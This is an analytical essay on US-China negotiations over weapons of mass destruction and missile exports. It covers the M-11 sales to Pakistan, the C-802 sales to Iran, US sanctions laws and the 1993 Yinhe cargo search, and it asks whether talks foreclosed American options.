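# US-China Negotiations on Weapons of Mass Destruction and AI: What They Achieved and Whether They Closed Off Options

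## What Washington and Beijing have negotiated over, and what closing off options means

Since the early 1990s the United States and China have negotiated over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, known as weapons of mass destruction (WMD), and over the missiles that can carry them. The early talks dealt mostly with Chinese exports, such as missiles and nuclear equipment for Pakistan, reactors for Iran, and chemicals that Washington suspected were bound for weapons programmes. The two governments have also discussed nuclear testing and China's own arsenal, and in 2024 they opened talks on artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026 they agreed to set up a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents.

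Americans have long disagreed about the value of such talks. Advocates of engagement want regular contact, incentives and bargains, often with sanctions in reserve. Advocates of a hard line distrust Chinese pledges and rely on sanctions, military strength and export controls (rules that ban sales of sensitive goods abroad or require a licence for them). The Congressional Research Service's January 2015 briefing, *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, covers both views. Some sceptics asked whether China's record justified a closer relationship, while others doubted that sanctions worked without more diplomacy. The two camps disagree partly about whether talking to Beijing takes options away from Washington or keeps them open.

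### The agreements

Nonproliferation is preventing weapons, or the means to make them, from spreading to more countries. Arms control is limiting the weapons a state already has, or how it tests, deploys or uses them. Robert Einhorn, who negotiated with China for the State Department through much of the 1990s, made the same distinction in the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast's *Assistant Secretary of State Robert Einhorn* (2019), and noted that efforts against chemical weapons involve both.

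The distinction affects what each government gives up. When Washington asks Beijing to stop an export, China gives up a sale and perhaps a favour to a friendly country. The United States does not change its own forces in return, though it may offer something else, such as lifting sanctions. A limit on arsenals or testing normally binds both countries. Risk-reduction measures, such as hotlines, notifications and the AI incident channel, are meant to prevent accidental war and do not limit any weapons.

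The central treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state make them, and all other members promise not to acquire them. A member may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear state only under safeguards. Safeguards are the audits and on-site inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

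Washington wanted more from China than the NPT required. The treaty permits peaceful nuclear trade, so selling Iran a safeguarded reactor broke no rule. American officials opposed such sales anyway because they feared a civilian programme could hide a military one, as Iraq's had in the 1980s. In *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, a doctoral thesis on the talks between 1980 and 2001, Medeiros (2002) concludes that American goals on Iran arguably went beyond any international accord.

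Missiles have no equivalent treaty. Seven industrial democracies formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987, after an American effort that began in late 1982. Speier (1995), a former Pentagon official, gives a first-hand account of that effort in *The Missile Technology Control Regime*. Members agree to restrain exports of missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km. The guidelines set a strong presumption against selling anything in Category I of the control list, which covers complete missiles, their major subsystems and the factories that make them. Governments have more discretion over Category II, which covers components, materials and technology, much of it with civilian uses. In January 1993 the members extended the guidelines to missiles meant for any WMD. No organisation checks compliance. The founders did not invite China. It promised in the early 1990s to follow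 the original guidelines and applied to join in 2004, but the members did not admit it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, requires them to destroy the weapons and production plants they have, and controls exports of certain chemicals. China signed it in January 1993 and ratified it in April 1997, four days before the convention took effect. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would ban nuclear testing worldwide and allow on-site inspection of a suspected violation if 30 of the 51 members of its governing body agree. China signed it in September 1996 but had not ratified it by January 2015.

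### China's change of policy

China at first opposed nonproliferation. In 1961, three years before the first Chinese nuclear test, Premier Zhou Enlai said that nuclear war would become less likely if all countries had nuclear weapons. A 1963 government statement favored their spread only to socialist countries, arguing that nuclear weapons helped peace in socialist hands and harmed it in imperialist ones. In 1968 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, dismissed the NPT as "a big nuclear collusion" between Washington and Moscow. According to The National Interest's *China and Non-Proliferation* (2003), China's declared purpose in those years was "breaking the hegemony of the superpowers".

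Medeiros, who collected the Chinese statements, thinks ideology played the smaller part. China had faced repeated American nuclear threats in the 1950s, wanted its own bomb, and did not want a treaty to get in the way. Its position softened once it had the bomb. Foreign Minister Chen Yi said in 1965 that it was unrealistic to ask China to help others make atomic bombs, and Beijing reportedly refused requests from Egypt in the late 1960s and from Libya in 1970. Fear of a nuclear-armed Japan also helped soften China's position.

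Accounts differ on how long China officially supported proliferation. In *China's Proliferation Policies and Practices*, testimony to a congressional commission, Cirincione says China declined to oppose proliferation through the 1970s, while Einhorn remembered Beijing speaking in favour of it for part of the 1980s. Medeiros cites a statement from early 1979 in which Deng Xiaoping still criticised nonproliferation but did not recommend the bomb to other countries. A dated statement is probably more reliable than memory, though the difference is only a few years.

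Chinese officials kept making one argument after the rhetoric faded. They held that countries wanted the bomb because the superpowers' arsenals threatened them. In this view, "vertical" proliferation, the growth of existing arsenals, caused "horizontal" proliferation, the spread to new states, so Washington and Moscow had to act first. This made nonproliferation mainly the superpowers' responsibility. It also gave China a reason to stay out of arms control, since its arsenal was tiny beside the superpowers' tens of thousands of warheads.

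China's nuclear exports in the 1980s were a good deal worse than its statements suggested. Medeiros lists exports without safeguards to Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and even China's rival India, which bought between 130 and 250 tonnes of heavy water for its reactors. Pakistan got the most, including, by Einhorn's account, a weapon design and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. None of this violated the NPT, because China had not joined it. China had joined the IAEA in 1984, and promised that year to ask buyers of its nuclear exports to accept safeguards.

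Washington muted its complaints while it needed China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. That need faded with the Cold War, and relations froze after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered the extent of Iraq's secret weapons programmes, and the trade in weapons technology became a much larger issue in Congress. On 10 August 1991 Premier Li Peng announced that China had agreed in principle to join the NPT, and it acceded on 9 March 1992.

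The reasons for that turn bear on whether Beijing responds to pressure or persuasion. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, written in September 1996, stresses pressure. China was an outcast after Tiananmen, the disclosures about Iraq had put suppliers under scrutiny, Beijing feared losing its normal tariff treatment in the American market, and Washington had not yet waived the sanctions it imposed in June 1991. The report adds that accession required little of China, because a recognised nuclear-weapon state could go on modernising its arsenal. Einhorn also cited the damage to China's reputation after Tiananmen, but added that Chinese leaders came to see that more nuclear-armed states around their borders would make China less secure.

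Medeiros interviewed Chinese officials and arms control specialists and found that debate over joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began in 1987 or 1988, before Tiananmen. Participants cited progress in US-Soviet arms reductions, the growing number of developing countries in the treaty, the danger of a Japanese or Taiwanese bomb, and the hope of buying American reactors. China's isolation after 1989 then led it to decide to join. France announced in June 1991 that it would join, which threatened to leave China as the only declared nuclear power outside the treaty. Li Peng announced China's decision during a visit by the prime minister of Japan, which supplied about 70 per cent of China's development aid.

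These explanations overlap more than they conflict, but they rest on different evidence. The American analysts inferred motives largely from timing. Medeiros's informants had some reason to present a retreat under pressure as a considered choice. If they dated the debate correctly, though, the sanctions of 1991 cannot fully explain the retreat.

### How US sanctions laws work

Much of Washington's leverage came from statutes that punish foreigners for spreading weapons technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions* (2010) sets them out provision by provision. Under most of them, if the president or the secretary of state finds that a foreign company or government has done something the law lists, the finding triggers a penalty. The president may then waive the penalty, usually by certifying to Congress that national security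 requires it.

Under the missile law of November 1990, for example, the penalty can depend heavily on whether a shipment held parts or a complete missile. The law applies when the president finds that a foreign person knowingly traded in MTCR-controlled goods in a way that helped a missile programme in a country outside the regime. If the goods fall in Category II, the offender loses American export licences and government contracts for missile equipment for two years. If they fall in Category I, the ban lasts at least two years and extends to all government contracts and to export licences for all munitions and other goods controlled for security reasons. If the transfer contributed substantially to a missile programme, the United States also bars imports of the offender's products. In 1991 an amendment by Senator Jesse Helms extended the sanctions in countries like China from the company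 to all government activity in missiles, electronics, space systems and military aircraft.

Under these US laws, what a foreign government or company knew matters as much as what was supplied. A 1994 law requires the Export-Import Bank, the US government's export lender, to refuse financing if the secretary of state finds that a country "willfully aided or abetted" a non-nuclear state in getting a bomb. A Chinese company's sale of equipment without Beijing's knowledge would not meet that test. For chemical and biological weapons, the test is whether a foreign person "knowingly and materially contributed" to another's programme. A few statutes instead withhold a benefit until the president certifies good conduct. Congress blocked American reactor sales to China on those terms in the 1980s.

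Presidents have defended the power to waive sanctions as what makes sanctions laws useful. Clinton (1998), in *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval Legislation*, vetoed a bill on missile aid to Iran because it would have punished foreigners on "credible information" alone and made waivers hard to grant. He argued that Washington would lose the cooperation of other governments, especially Russia. A few months later Stuart Eizenstat, a senior State Department official, told Congress that automatic sanctions on India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests had worked against American interests, as the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Seeks Flexibility in Imposing Sanctions* reported. Both men spoke for an administration that wanted more discretion over sanctions. Critics accused it and its predecessors of using that discretion to excuse clear violations for the sake of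 business.

### Closing off an option and keeping it open

A strategic option is an action a government can still take, such as imposing sanctions, tightening export controls, building a weapon or walking out of the talks. Closing off an option means making it unlawful, too damaging to use or politically unavailable. If a president declines to impose a penalty but a successor could impose it just as easily the next year, the option remains open.

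Talks could foreclose options in four ways.

- By a binding commitment. A state that ratifies a test ban cannot lawfully test while it remains a party and the treaty is in force.
- By a concession traded away. Washington might lift a sanction or license a technology in return for a pledge. It can reimpose the sanction after a new offence, but it cannot take back technology that has already reached a Chinese factory.
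- By delay. While diplomats meet, the other side ships the missiles or builds the weapon, and the chance to prevent it passes.
- By reluctance. Officials put off a finding, a penalty or a new export control because it might end the talks, although the law still permits all of them.

Reluctance is the hardest to document because it leaves no text. Clinton came close to describing something like it in 1998, when he told a group of evangelical leaders that automatic sanctions press officials to "fudge" their findings. Deseret News' *Clinton assails automatic sanctions* noted that he did not admit to any fudging by his own administration. He was complaining about penalties that Congress had made automatic, not about the risk of losing negotiations. His remark therefore shows that officials may bend a finding to avoid its consequences, but not how often they have done so to protect talks.

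Talks could also preserve options. They could slow the other side's exports or weapons programme, leaving more time to respond. They could yield information from an inspection, an answer to an accusation, or a refusal to answer. They could win over allies who will join in penalties only after Washington has tried diplomacy. And they could keep penalties available as a threat against the next violation. Einhorn, who was defending his life's work, described his method in those terms: threaten sanctions, impose them if necessary, and use them as leverage for a better arrangement.

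A single bargain can do both. If Washington waives a penalty in exchange for a precise pledge, it gives up the punishment for one sale but gains a clearer standard for judging later ones. An option that disappeared during talks may have disappeared for some other reason, so the fair comparison is with what would probably have happened without the talks. The same tests apply to Beijing, which could also bind itself, trade something away, or lose time.

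Each negotiation therefore raises the same questions. What did each side give and get? Did each side keep its pledge, and does the evidence come from inspectors, intelligence agencies or only the negotiators? What could each government no longer do afterwards?

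## Missile exports to Pakistan and Iran: sanctions exchanged for pledges, 1991 to 2006

In 1988 Pakistan reportedly ordered M-11 missiles from China. The order led to the first two deals in which Washington lifted sanctions in return for a Chinese pledge. The M-11 is a solid-fuel ballistic missile carried on a truck, so a crew can fire it at short notice. It can carry 500 kg for 300 km, exactly the threshold of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). According to the Congressional Research Service's 1996 study, China first showed the missile in 1988 and flight-tested it in 1990.

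The sale alarmed American officials because Pakistan and India could both assemble nuclear weapons and might fight over Kashmir. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush had suspended aid to Pakistan because he could no longer certify that it had no nuclear device. China saw Pakistan as an old friend that needed help against India. Its officials also argued that missiles were no more destabilising than combat aircraft. American officials answered that many countries could defend themselves against aircraft but none had a reliable defence against missiles, so a neighbour that feared an attack might strike first.

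### The first sanctions and the first pledge

In April 1991 newspapers reported that US intelligence had spotted M-11 launcher trucks in Pakistan. In June the Bush administration sanctioned two Chinese state companies: China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which launched satellites, and China Precision Machinery Import-Export Corporation (CPMIEC), which marketed missiles. The administration also stopped licensing exports to China of high-speed computers, missile technology and satellites to be launched on Chinese rockets. James Lilley, a former ambassador to Beijing, told a Senate hearing six years later that the administration had looked for goods that China wanted badly and could hardly get elsewhere, and had settled on Hughes satellites and Cray supercomputers (U.S. Senate, *Proliferation*, 1997).

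Secretary of State James Baker obtained an oral promise in Beijing in November 1991. At a press conference with no Chinese official beside him, he said that China intended to observe the MTCR guidelines and that the Americans understood this to cover the M-11 and the longer-range M-9. A Chinese spokesman then said only that China "may consider" observing them. Washington asked for a firmer commitment and got it in stages. China stated that it "intends to abide" by the regime, Foreign Minister Qian Qichen sent a private letter in February 1992, and later that month China said publicly that it would follow the guidelines once the United States had lifted the sanctions. The public Chinese statements did not name the M-11. Washington waived the sanctions on 23 March 1992, about fifteen months before their two-year term was due to end.

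The pledge held only until November 1992, when China made another M-11 shipment to Pakistan. In early December, newspapers reported that intelligence analysts had seen perhaps two dozen missiles there. When Washington complained, China replied that the regime did not cover the M-11 and that it was therefore keeping its word. Paula DeSutter, the assistant secretary of state for verification and compliance, described this exchange in testimony printed in the State Department's *China Should Tighten Missile Controls, U.S. Official Says* (2003).

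Lilley still thought the 1991 sanctions had worked for a while, stopping sales for about eleven months until November 1992, when the Bush administration had just lost the election and was in no position to renew them. The pause may have been shorter, since press reports in January 1992 already described Chinese deliveries of missile guidance units to Pakistan.

### The lighter penalty of 1993

The Clinton administration took until 24 August 1993 to act on the November shipment. It found that China had sent Pakistan equipment related to the M-11, but made no finding on whether China had sent the missiles themselves. That put the offence in Category II, which carried a two-year ban limited to missile goods. A finding that China had shipped complete missiles would have required the much wider Category I ban. The administration applied the Category II ban to Pakistan's defence ministry and, using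 the Helms amendment, to eleven Chinese aerospace bodies.

Einhorn has explained the choice in two ways. As deputy assistant secretary of state in April 1997, he told a U.S. Senate hearing that the government had reached no conclusion about complete missiles because the evidence fell short of the high standard it required. In 2019 he told the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast that the administration had been ready to give China "a bit of a pass" and had sanctioned it for "the lesser offense". He reasoned that any sanctions would hurt China's reputation and that Washington could then lift them in exchange for better conduct.

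The two accounts are partly compatible. According to press reports collected by the Congressional Research Service, most of the intelligence community believed by 1995 that more than 30 M-11s sat in crates at Pakistan's Sargodha air base. Their evidence included intercepted messages, informants' reports and satellite photographs of the crates, but no photograph of a missile outside one, so a careful lawyer could have hesitated in good faith. But Einhorn also told the senators that the government's confidence was too low for a decision with "very far-reaching consequences". The size of the penalty therefore seems to have affected how much proof officials demanded, which is close to what Clinton complained of in 1998.

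### The deal of October 1994

In practice the sanctions mostly affected satellites. American satellites contained components on the MTCR's control list, and China Great Wall, which launched them for about $40 million to $50 million each, was one of the eleven sanctioned bodies. American manufacturers also stood to lose contracts, and Hughes Aircraft and Martin Marietta lobbied the White House for relief, with support from the Commerce Department. Within a week of the announcement, Winston Lord, the assistant secretary of state, said that Washington was ready to meet the Chinese at any time to find a way to lift the sanctions.

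That haste is unlikely to have strengthened the American bargaining position. In November 1993 the administration offered President Jiang Zemin a waiver in exchange for a more detailed pledge. Jiang agreed only to "discussions" and criticised American sales of F-16 fighters to Taiwan.

The deadlock lasted thirteen months. On 4 October 1994 Secretary of State Warren Christopher and Qian Qichen signed a joint statement in which China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Both governments reaffirmed their commitments to the MTCR guidelines. The United States lifted the sanctions effective 1 November.

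The words "inherently capable" closed the 1992 loophole. A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, so a seller could fit a heavy one, advertise a range just under 300 km and claim that the rules didn't apply. Under the new wording, only the missile's actual capability counted, and both governments accepted that the rules covered the M-11. The two ministers also signed a single text, which Baker had not managed to secure. In return, Washington lifted the lighter sanctions about ten months before they would have expired anyway, in August 1995.

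However, the explicit ban covered only missiles. Both rounds of sanctions had punished the sale of missile components and technology. Those items were covered only by the general reaffirmation of the guidelines, which each government could interpret in its own way.

### How many missiles did the deal stop?

Einhorn credits the deal with cutting the sale short. He told the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast that, according to the information he had, China had sent 34 missiles and planned to send "well over ninety". If he is right, the deal kept at least 56 missiles out of Pakistan, which received at most 38 per cent of its order.

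That number holds only if the plan was firm, and arms orders often shrink. One press report from September 1994 helps Einhorn's case. It said Pakistan had agreed that August to pay CPMIEC another $15 million towards the 1988 contract, on top of $83 million paid in late 1992. The contract therefore seems to have still been active six weeks before the joint statement, though Pakistan may have been paying for missiles it already had.

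The intelligence about the crates and the plan also has to be right, and Einhorn did not say how the agencies arrived at either figure. The deal has to be the reason China stopped, but Beijing might have halted at 34 for its own reasons. Without the deal, it might also have resumed deliveries when the sanctions ran out in 1995, in which case the deal achieved more than keeping the sanctions for another ten months would have.

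There is decent evidence that China stopped. Einhorn told the senators in 1997 that the US government had no reason to believe China had exported any such missiles since the deal. The harshest witness that day, Gary Milhollin, a law professor who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, did not contest this but objected that China had promised too little.

### Parts and a factory

Milhollin pointed out that Washington had twice imposed two-year sanctions and lifted them early in exchange for a promise, and that the exports had continued each time. He called the 1994 promise "illusory". His main evidence was a factory that China was helping Pakistan to build, which he said could be producing M-11s within a year. The Congressional Research Service had described the same project in 1996. It reported that the intelligence agencies agreed that China was supplying blueprints and equipment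 for a missile plant in Rawalpindi, but disagreed about whether the plant would make whole M-11s or only some major components. The Chinese foreign ministry called the story "entirely groundless".

The factory matters a great deal to Einhorn's arithmetic. On Milhollin's timetable, it would have opened around the spring of 1998, three and a half years after the deal. If it made complete missiles, the deal had only delayed the missing 56, and Pakistan could build more than it had ever ordered. The MTCR guidelines treat a missile factory as seriously as a missile, but the explicit ban of 1994 did not mention factories.

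Washington and Beijing interpreted the general commitment very differently. Einhorn conceded at the hearing that China did not appear to read the guidelines as restrictively as the regime's members did. According to DeSutter's later testimony, China had already declared in October 1996 that its earlier agreements did not cover the items in the MTCR Annex, the list of controlled equipment and technology. From then on, American officials knew that Beijing understood the pledge to cover little beyond complete missiles.

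Milhollin, relying partly on officials he did not name, also accused the State Department of shelving the evidence. He said the executive branch had finished the legal and factual studies needed to impose missile sanctions again, but officials had not acted on them because doing so would mean giving up engagement. He added that the law did not require proof of a finished missile, since it also covered a company that "conspires or attempts" to export missile technology. Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican from Alaska, raised a similar concern, suggesting that if a country shipped a weapon piece by piece, the administration could not act under its reading of the law until the last piece had arrived.

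Einhorn replied that sanctions required a higher standard of proof than a policy judgement did, and that diplomats could protest about a shipment without a formal finding. He also thought that threatening sanctions often worked better than imposing them, because a penalty already in force gives the other side no further reason to comply. Milhollin agreed that pressure was what moved Beijing, but the two differed over how much Washington should get before easing it.

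Lilley raised a difficulty for both of them. When the committee's chairman asked whether the United States could use satellites and supercomputers as leverage again, he said it was too late, because China could now buy them elsewhere. Foreign competition had taken away one of Washington's strategic options. But for part of the period when that leverage was strongest, Washington had exchanged waivers for pledges that Beijing interpreted narrowly.

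### Anti-ship missiles for Iran

China's sale of C-802 missiles to Iran did not break any Chinese pledge to follow the MTCR. The C-802 is an anti-ship cruise missile, which flies under power all the way to its target. Its range is only about 60 miles (roughly 100 km), far below the MTCR threshold. The relevant rule was a US law, the Iran-Iraq Arms Nonproliferation Act of 1992, sponsored by Senators Al Gore and John McCain. It penalises anyone who knowingly and materially helps either country acquire "destabilizing numbers and types" of advanced conventional weapons.

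Iran test-fired a C-802 in January 1996, so nobody in Washington doubted that the sale had happened. Lilley told the US Senate hearing that Iran already had 60 to 100 of the missiles. It could move them by truck, hide them in caves along the coast and prepare them for launch in 25 minutes, whereas the older Chinese Silkworm took hours. Lilley said the C-802 was based on the French Exocet. Iraq had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with Exocets in 1987, killing 37 of its crew. About 15,000 Americans served in the US Fifth Fleet in the Gulf, and its commander, Vice Admiral Scott Redd, held three press conferences in 1996 to complain about the sales.

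Einhorn agreed that the missiles endangered American forces, but said the administration, including its military officials, had studied the transfers and concluded that they were not yet destabilising in number or type. Questioned by Senator Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, he said the government had decided that the law did not apply to the C-802s, whereas it had been unable to decide on complete M-11s.

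Lilley thought the law plainly did apply. It is hard to prove him right, because "destabilizing" is a vague word. But Einhorn did not say how many missiles would have been destabilizing, and if 60 within reach of an American fleet were not, it is difficult to guess what would have been. The penalties for a foreign government were severe and included the loss of Export-Import Bank financing, so there was again a strong reason not to reach a finding. The administration declined to use the law but promised to watch for further deliveries, which kept the legal option open.

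According to Lilley, Beijing objected that the United States had written the law without consulting China and could not use it to change Chinese conduct. Beijing also drew a parallel with American arms sales to Taiwan, but Washington rejected the comparison.

The danger Lilley described was real, though the first ship hit was not American. Peter Rodman, an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress's U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2006) that the Lebanese militia Hezbollah had hit an Israeli naval vessel with a Chinese-designed C-802 missile on 15 July 2006. The missile had presumably come through Iran, Hezbollah's patron.

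### The pledge of November 2000

In June 1998, the month after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, the American and Chinese presidents said in a joint statement that their policy was to prevent exports that could help India or Pakistan build nuclear weapons or the ballistic missiles to carry them. DeSutter testified that Chinese missile-related transfers continued anyway.

After further negotiations, China made a broader pledge on 21 November 2000 not to help any country "in any way" to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It defined these by the usual thresholds of a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range. China also promised to publish a comprehensive list of controlled missile items "at an early date" and to enforce its existing measures until then, according to the Chinese text that the Acronym Institute reproduced. The new pledge covered components and technology,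 which the explicit ban of 1994 had not. This was a considerable concession, because China had insisted for years on its right to sell missile parts, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Skip Sanctions After China Arms Vow* noted.

In return, the Clinton administration waived the sanctions that the law required for past Chinese help to Pakistan and Iran. It also resumed processing applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets (Scoblic 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*). Washington still sanctioned the Pakistani and Iranian buyers.

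The State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, also said that the transfers to Pakistan had included whole missiles, according to CBS News' *China Arms Sanctions Dropped*. The administration had avoided that finding in 1993 and still had not made it in 1997. It now made the finding and waived the penalty on the same day.

If these were the M-11s of 1992, as seems likely, Washington had kept its right to impose the heavier penalty despite the 1994 deal. It held that option for eight years before the administration exchanged it for a better pledge. The waiver did not apply to future transfers, Boucher said in remarks published as the Washington File's *Excerpts of Boucher Statement* (2000), so Washington could still punish later sales.

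### New regulations and repeated sanctions

George W. Bush's incoming administration used that right within ten months, in September 2001, when it sanctioned the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for shipping missile technology to Pakistan in breach of the new pledge. The two governments had discussed the matter days earlier, in late August, and Boucher had said that month that sanctions were "certainly not our preferred course". The Arms Control Association thought an agreement at those talks would probably have allowed another waiver, but an administration official denied any link between the talks and the sanctions.

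China denied that the company had done anything of the kind. DeSutter told the same commission in July 2003 that Chinese officials had been more forthcoming in later private conversations.

China published the promised control list in August 2002, 21 months after the pledge. DeSutter called it "a significant and welcome step" but listed its defects. It was shorter than the MTCR's list and left out items such as ammonium dinitramide, an advanced ingredient of solid rocket fuel. Unlike the MTCR guidelines, the regulations did not specifically ban the export of complete missile factories, a striking gap after the reports about Rawalpindi. They also gave officials no criteria for approving sales. China did not appear to be enforcing the controls at its borders, and it still needed a way to check that buyers used the goods as promised.

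The Bush administration relied much more on penalties than its predecessor had. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), by April 2004 the administration had sanctioned Chinese companies and other bodies ten times over missile or chemical exports to Pakistan and Iran, but never the Chinese government itself. In May 2003 it barred all imports from NORINCO, a large state arms and industrial conglomerate, and it sanctioned the company again in July. DeSutter said foreign firms could trade in materials for weapons of mass destruction or with the United States, but not both.

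The case of CPMIEC, one of the two companies sanctioned in 1991, shows the limits of that approach. Washington sanctioned it or its parent organisation in 1991, 1993, 2002 and 2003, and DeSutter still listed it among the "serial proliferators". Waivers had weakened the first two rounds, as advocates of a hard line can fairly point out, but the later rounds did not stop the exports quickly either.

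DeSutter argued instead that every Chinese step forward, from the pledges of 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000 to the regulations of 2002, came when Washington imposed sanctions or was about to. The timing supports her, but in 1992, 1994 and 2000 China also received sanctions relief in return, so those cases cannot show what pressure alone would have achieved.

### What had changed by 2006

When DeSutter returned to the commission three years later, she reported some progress. China had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, in May 2004. It had also backed United Nations resolutions on the North Korean and Iranian programmes, published papers explaining its export rules, and shown signs of stricter enforcement. In 2003 she had cited missile-related transfers to Pakistan, Iran, North Korea and Libya, but in 2006 she said the transfers since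 the pledge had gone primarily to Iran and North Korea (DeSutter 2006, *The Administration's Perspective on China's Record on Nonproliferation*).

The basic complaint was still that Chinese firms were exporting items on China's own control list and making "considerable contributions" to ballistic missile programmes. Many of the sellers were the same firms as before. In June 2006 Washington had penalised four more companies for supporting Iran's missile programme, including the American representative of a Chinese firm. Rodman, speaking for the Defense Department at the same hearing, called Chinese enforcement "uneven".

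Chinese officials often blamed an inexperienced bureaucracy and companies that ignored the central government. DeSutter doubted that this was the whole explanation, because some repeat offenders were state-owned. But she had admitted in 2003 that the US government did not know how much the Chinese authorities knew about the sales or were involved in them. She was accusing China on the basis of secret intelligence, but unlike Einhorn, she was not defending a deal of her own, so her acknowledgment of improvements probably deserves some trust.

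### Where the pledges stand now

China seems to be keeping its narrow promise of 1994. Official American reports indicate that the Chinese government has stopped transferring complete missile systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (updated May 2026). This fits Einhorn's claim better than Milhollin's view that the promise was worthless, though it does not prove that the deal caused the change.

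The broader promise of 2000, not to help "in any way", has been kept much less well. The State Department reported that Chinese firms and individuals worked in 2023 and 2024 to supply weapons-related technology to programmes in North Korea, Iran and Pakistan. In April 2026 it said entities in China were Iran's main source of a range of equipment and technology used in its ballistic missiles.

The United States has continued to penalise the sellers. In October 2023 and again in April 2024 it sanctioned three China-based suppliers to Pakistan's missile programme, and in September 2024 it sanctioned another for helping Pakistan obtain equipment for testing large rocket motors. Three rounds of sanctions between February and May 2025 concerned Iran, including one against a network buying propellant ingredients for the Revolutionary Guard. The United States still uses the legal option that Boucher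 reserved in 2000, but the trade has continued.

Whether China is breaking its pledges depends on how much the government knows about the transfers and how hard it tries to stop them. Lyle Goldstein, a China specialist quoted in Defense Priorities' *China's missile, nuclear secrets still spreading despite promises of non-proliferation, report says* (2026), thinks it quite possible that the current activities are illicit or lack the government's approval, because Beijing has seemed nervous about such cooperation. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said in 2017 that even if the state does not sponsor the sales, it has not devoted the effort or resources to stopping them, and that after 20 years "it becomes a choice". In 2022 the United States raised a number of cases with China and asked it to investigate and stop the transfers.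 Most were still unresolved when the State Department reported on them the following year.

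## The search of the cargo ship Yinhe in 1993 and the dispute over chemical exports

In the summer of 1993, while preparing its missile sanctions, the Clinton administration claimed that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The claim was wrong, and Chinese diplomats brought it up for years. But American officials said other Chinese firms did sell such goods to Iran, and the United States sanctioned some of them in 1997.

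### The accusation

The *Yinhe*, a container ship, left the port of Dalian on 15 July 1993. American intelligence agencies believed it carried thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, an ingredient of nerve gas. Iran was a plausible customer because Iraqi chemical weapons had caused tens of thousands of Iranian casualties in the war of 1980 to 1988, and the agencies had learned that summer of a large Iranian order for chemicals from China.

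John Tkacik, the State Department's chief intelligence analyst for China during the dispute, recalled in a 2001 interview excerpted in *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018) that officials thought the information about the shipment was "solid gold". It went into the president's daily intelligence briefing, and Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, insisted on stopping the shipment. The CIA feared that the Chinese would get rid of the evidence if Washington warned them, so American diplomats first asked only a general question about Chinese law. The Foreign Ministry replied that selling the chemical to Iran would be illegal. Washington did not complain about the ship until it had left Chinese ports.

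From 23 July, American officials repeatedly told Beijing what they believed was aboard. On 7 August, Assistant Foreign Minister Qin Huasen summoned Ambassador Stapleton Roy, protested, and said a Chinese investigation had found the allegations groundless. According to the Roanoke Times' *Chinese Ship Stopped by U.S* (1993), Qin suggested that the two governments inspect the ship together at its first unloading port in the Middle East.

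Einhorn told the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast that Roy called him at home on a Saturday morning, presumably the same day. Roy said the offer meant that the goods were not on the ship and that Washington should drop the matter. His reasoning was sound, since a government that thought the chemicals were aboard had little reason to invite Americans to look. The offer could not prove that the ship wasn't carrying them, because an exporter might have deceived Beijing too, but it gave Washington good reason to agree to the inspection quickly and say little in public.

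American officials did the opposite. Two days later, one intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that the ship carried "tens of tons" of chemicals and that "we know" they were bound for Iran's chemical weapons plants (*Chemicals on Chinese Ship Usable for Arms, U.S. Says*, 1993). The Independent's *US cargo threat* reported that Secretary of State Christopher claimed to have "reliable information" that chemical weapons were aboard, although the agencies had alleged only ingredients for them. The State Department's spokesman, Mike McCurry, called the shipment a clear violation of international agreements. That was doubtful even if the chemicals were there, because the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China had signed, was not yet in force. In 1996 the Congressional Research Service was still advising Congress that such transfers might call for sanctions under American law but would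 not violate any treaty.

### The search at Dammam

Three weeks passed between Qin's offer and the search. Washington at first wanted American warships to conduct the search, and Beijing refused. The United States had no right to board the ship on the high seas, as the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993) noted. Several Gulf states would not let the *Yinhe* dock, so it waited offshore and took food and water from a supply vessel. Saudi Arabia, which was on good terms with both governments, agreed to receive the ship at Dammam.

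Beijing objected to a search by the US Navy, but it proposed a joint inspection in port from the start. The reports from 1993 do not support Tkacik's recollection that China refused any inspection until it gave in to Lake's persistence.

Saudi and Chinese officials led the search, which began on 28 August, and American experts advised them. By Tkacik's account, the Americans went straight to the suspect container and found "toys, ballpoint pens, and a lot of anodyne stuff". The inspectors then searched the rest of the cargo, more than 600 containers. According to Saudi sources quoted in the Roanoke Times' *China Rebukes U.S. Error* (1993), they found some chemicals, but apparently not the ones Washington had described. On 4 September McCurry admitted that the inspection had "revealed no evidence of these chemicals aboard that ship".

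### Why the intelligence was wrong

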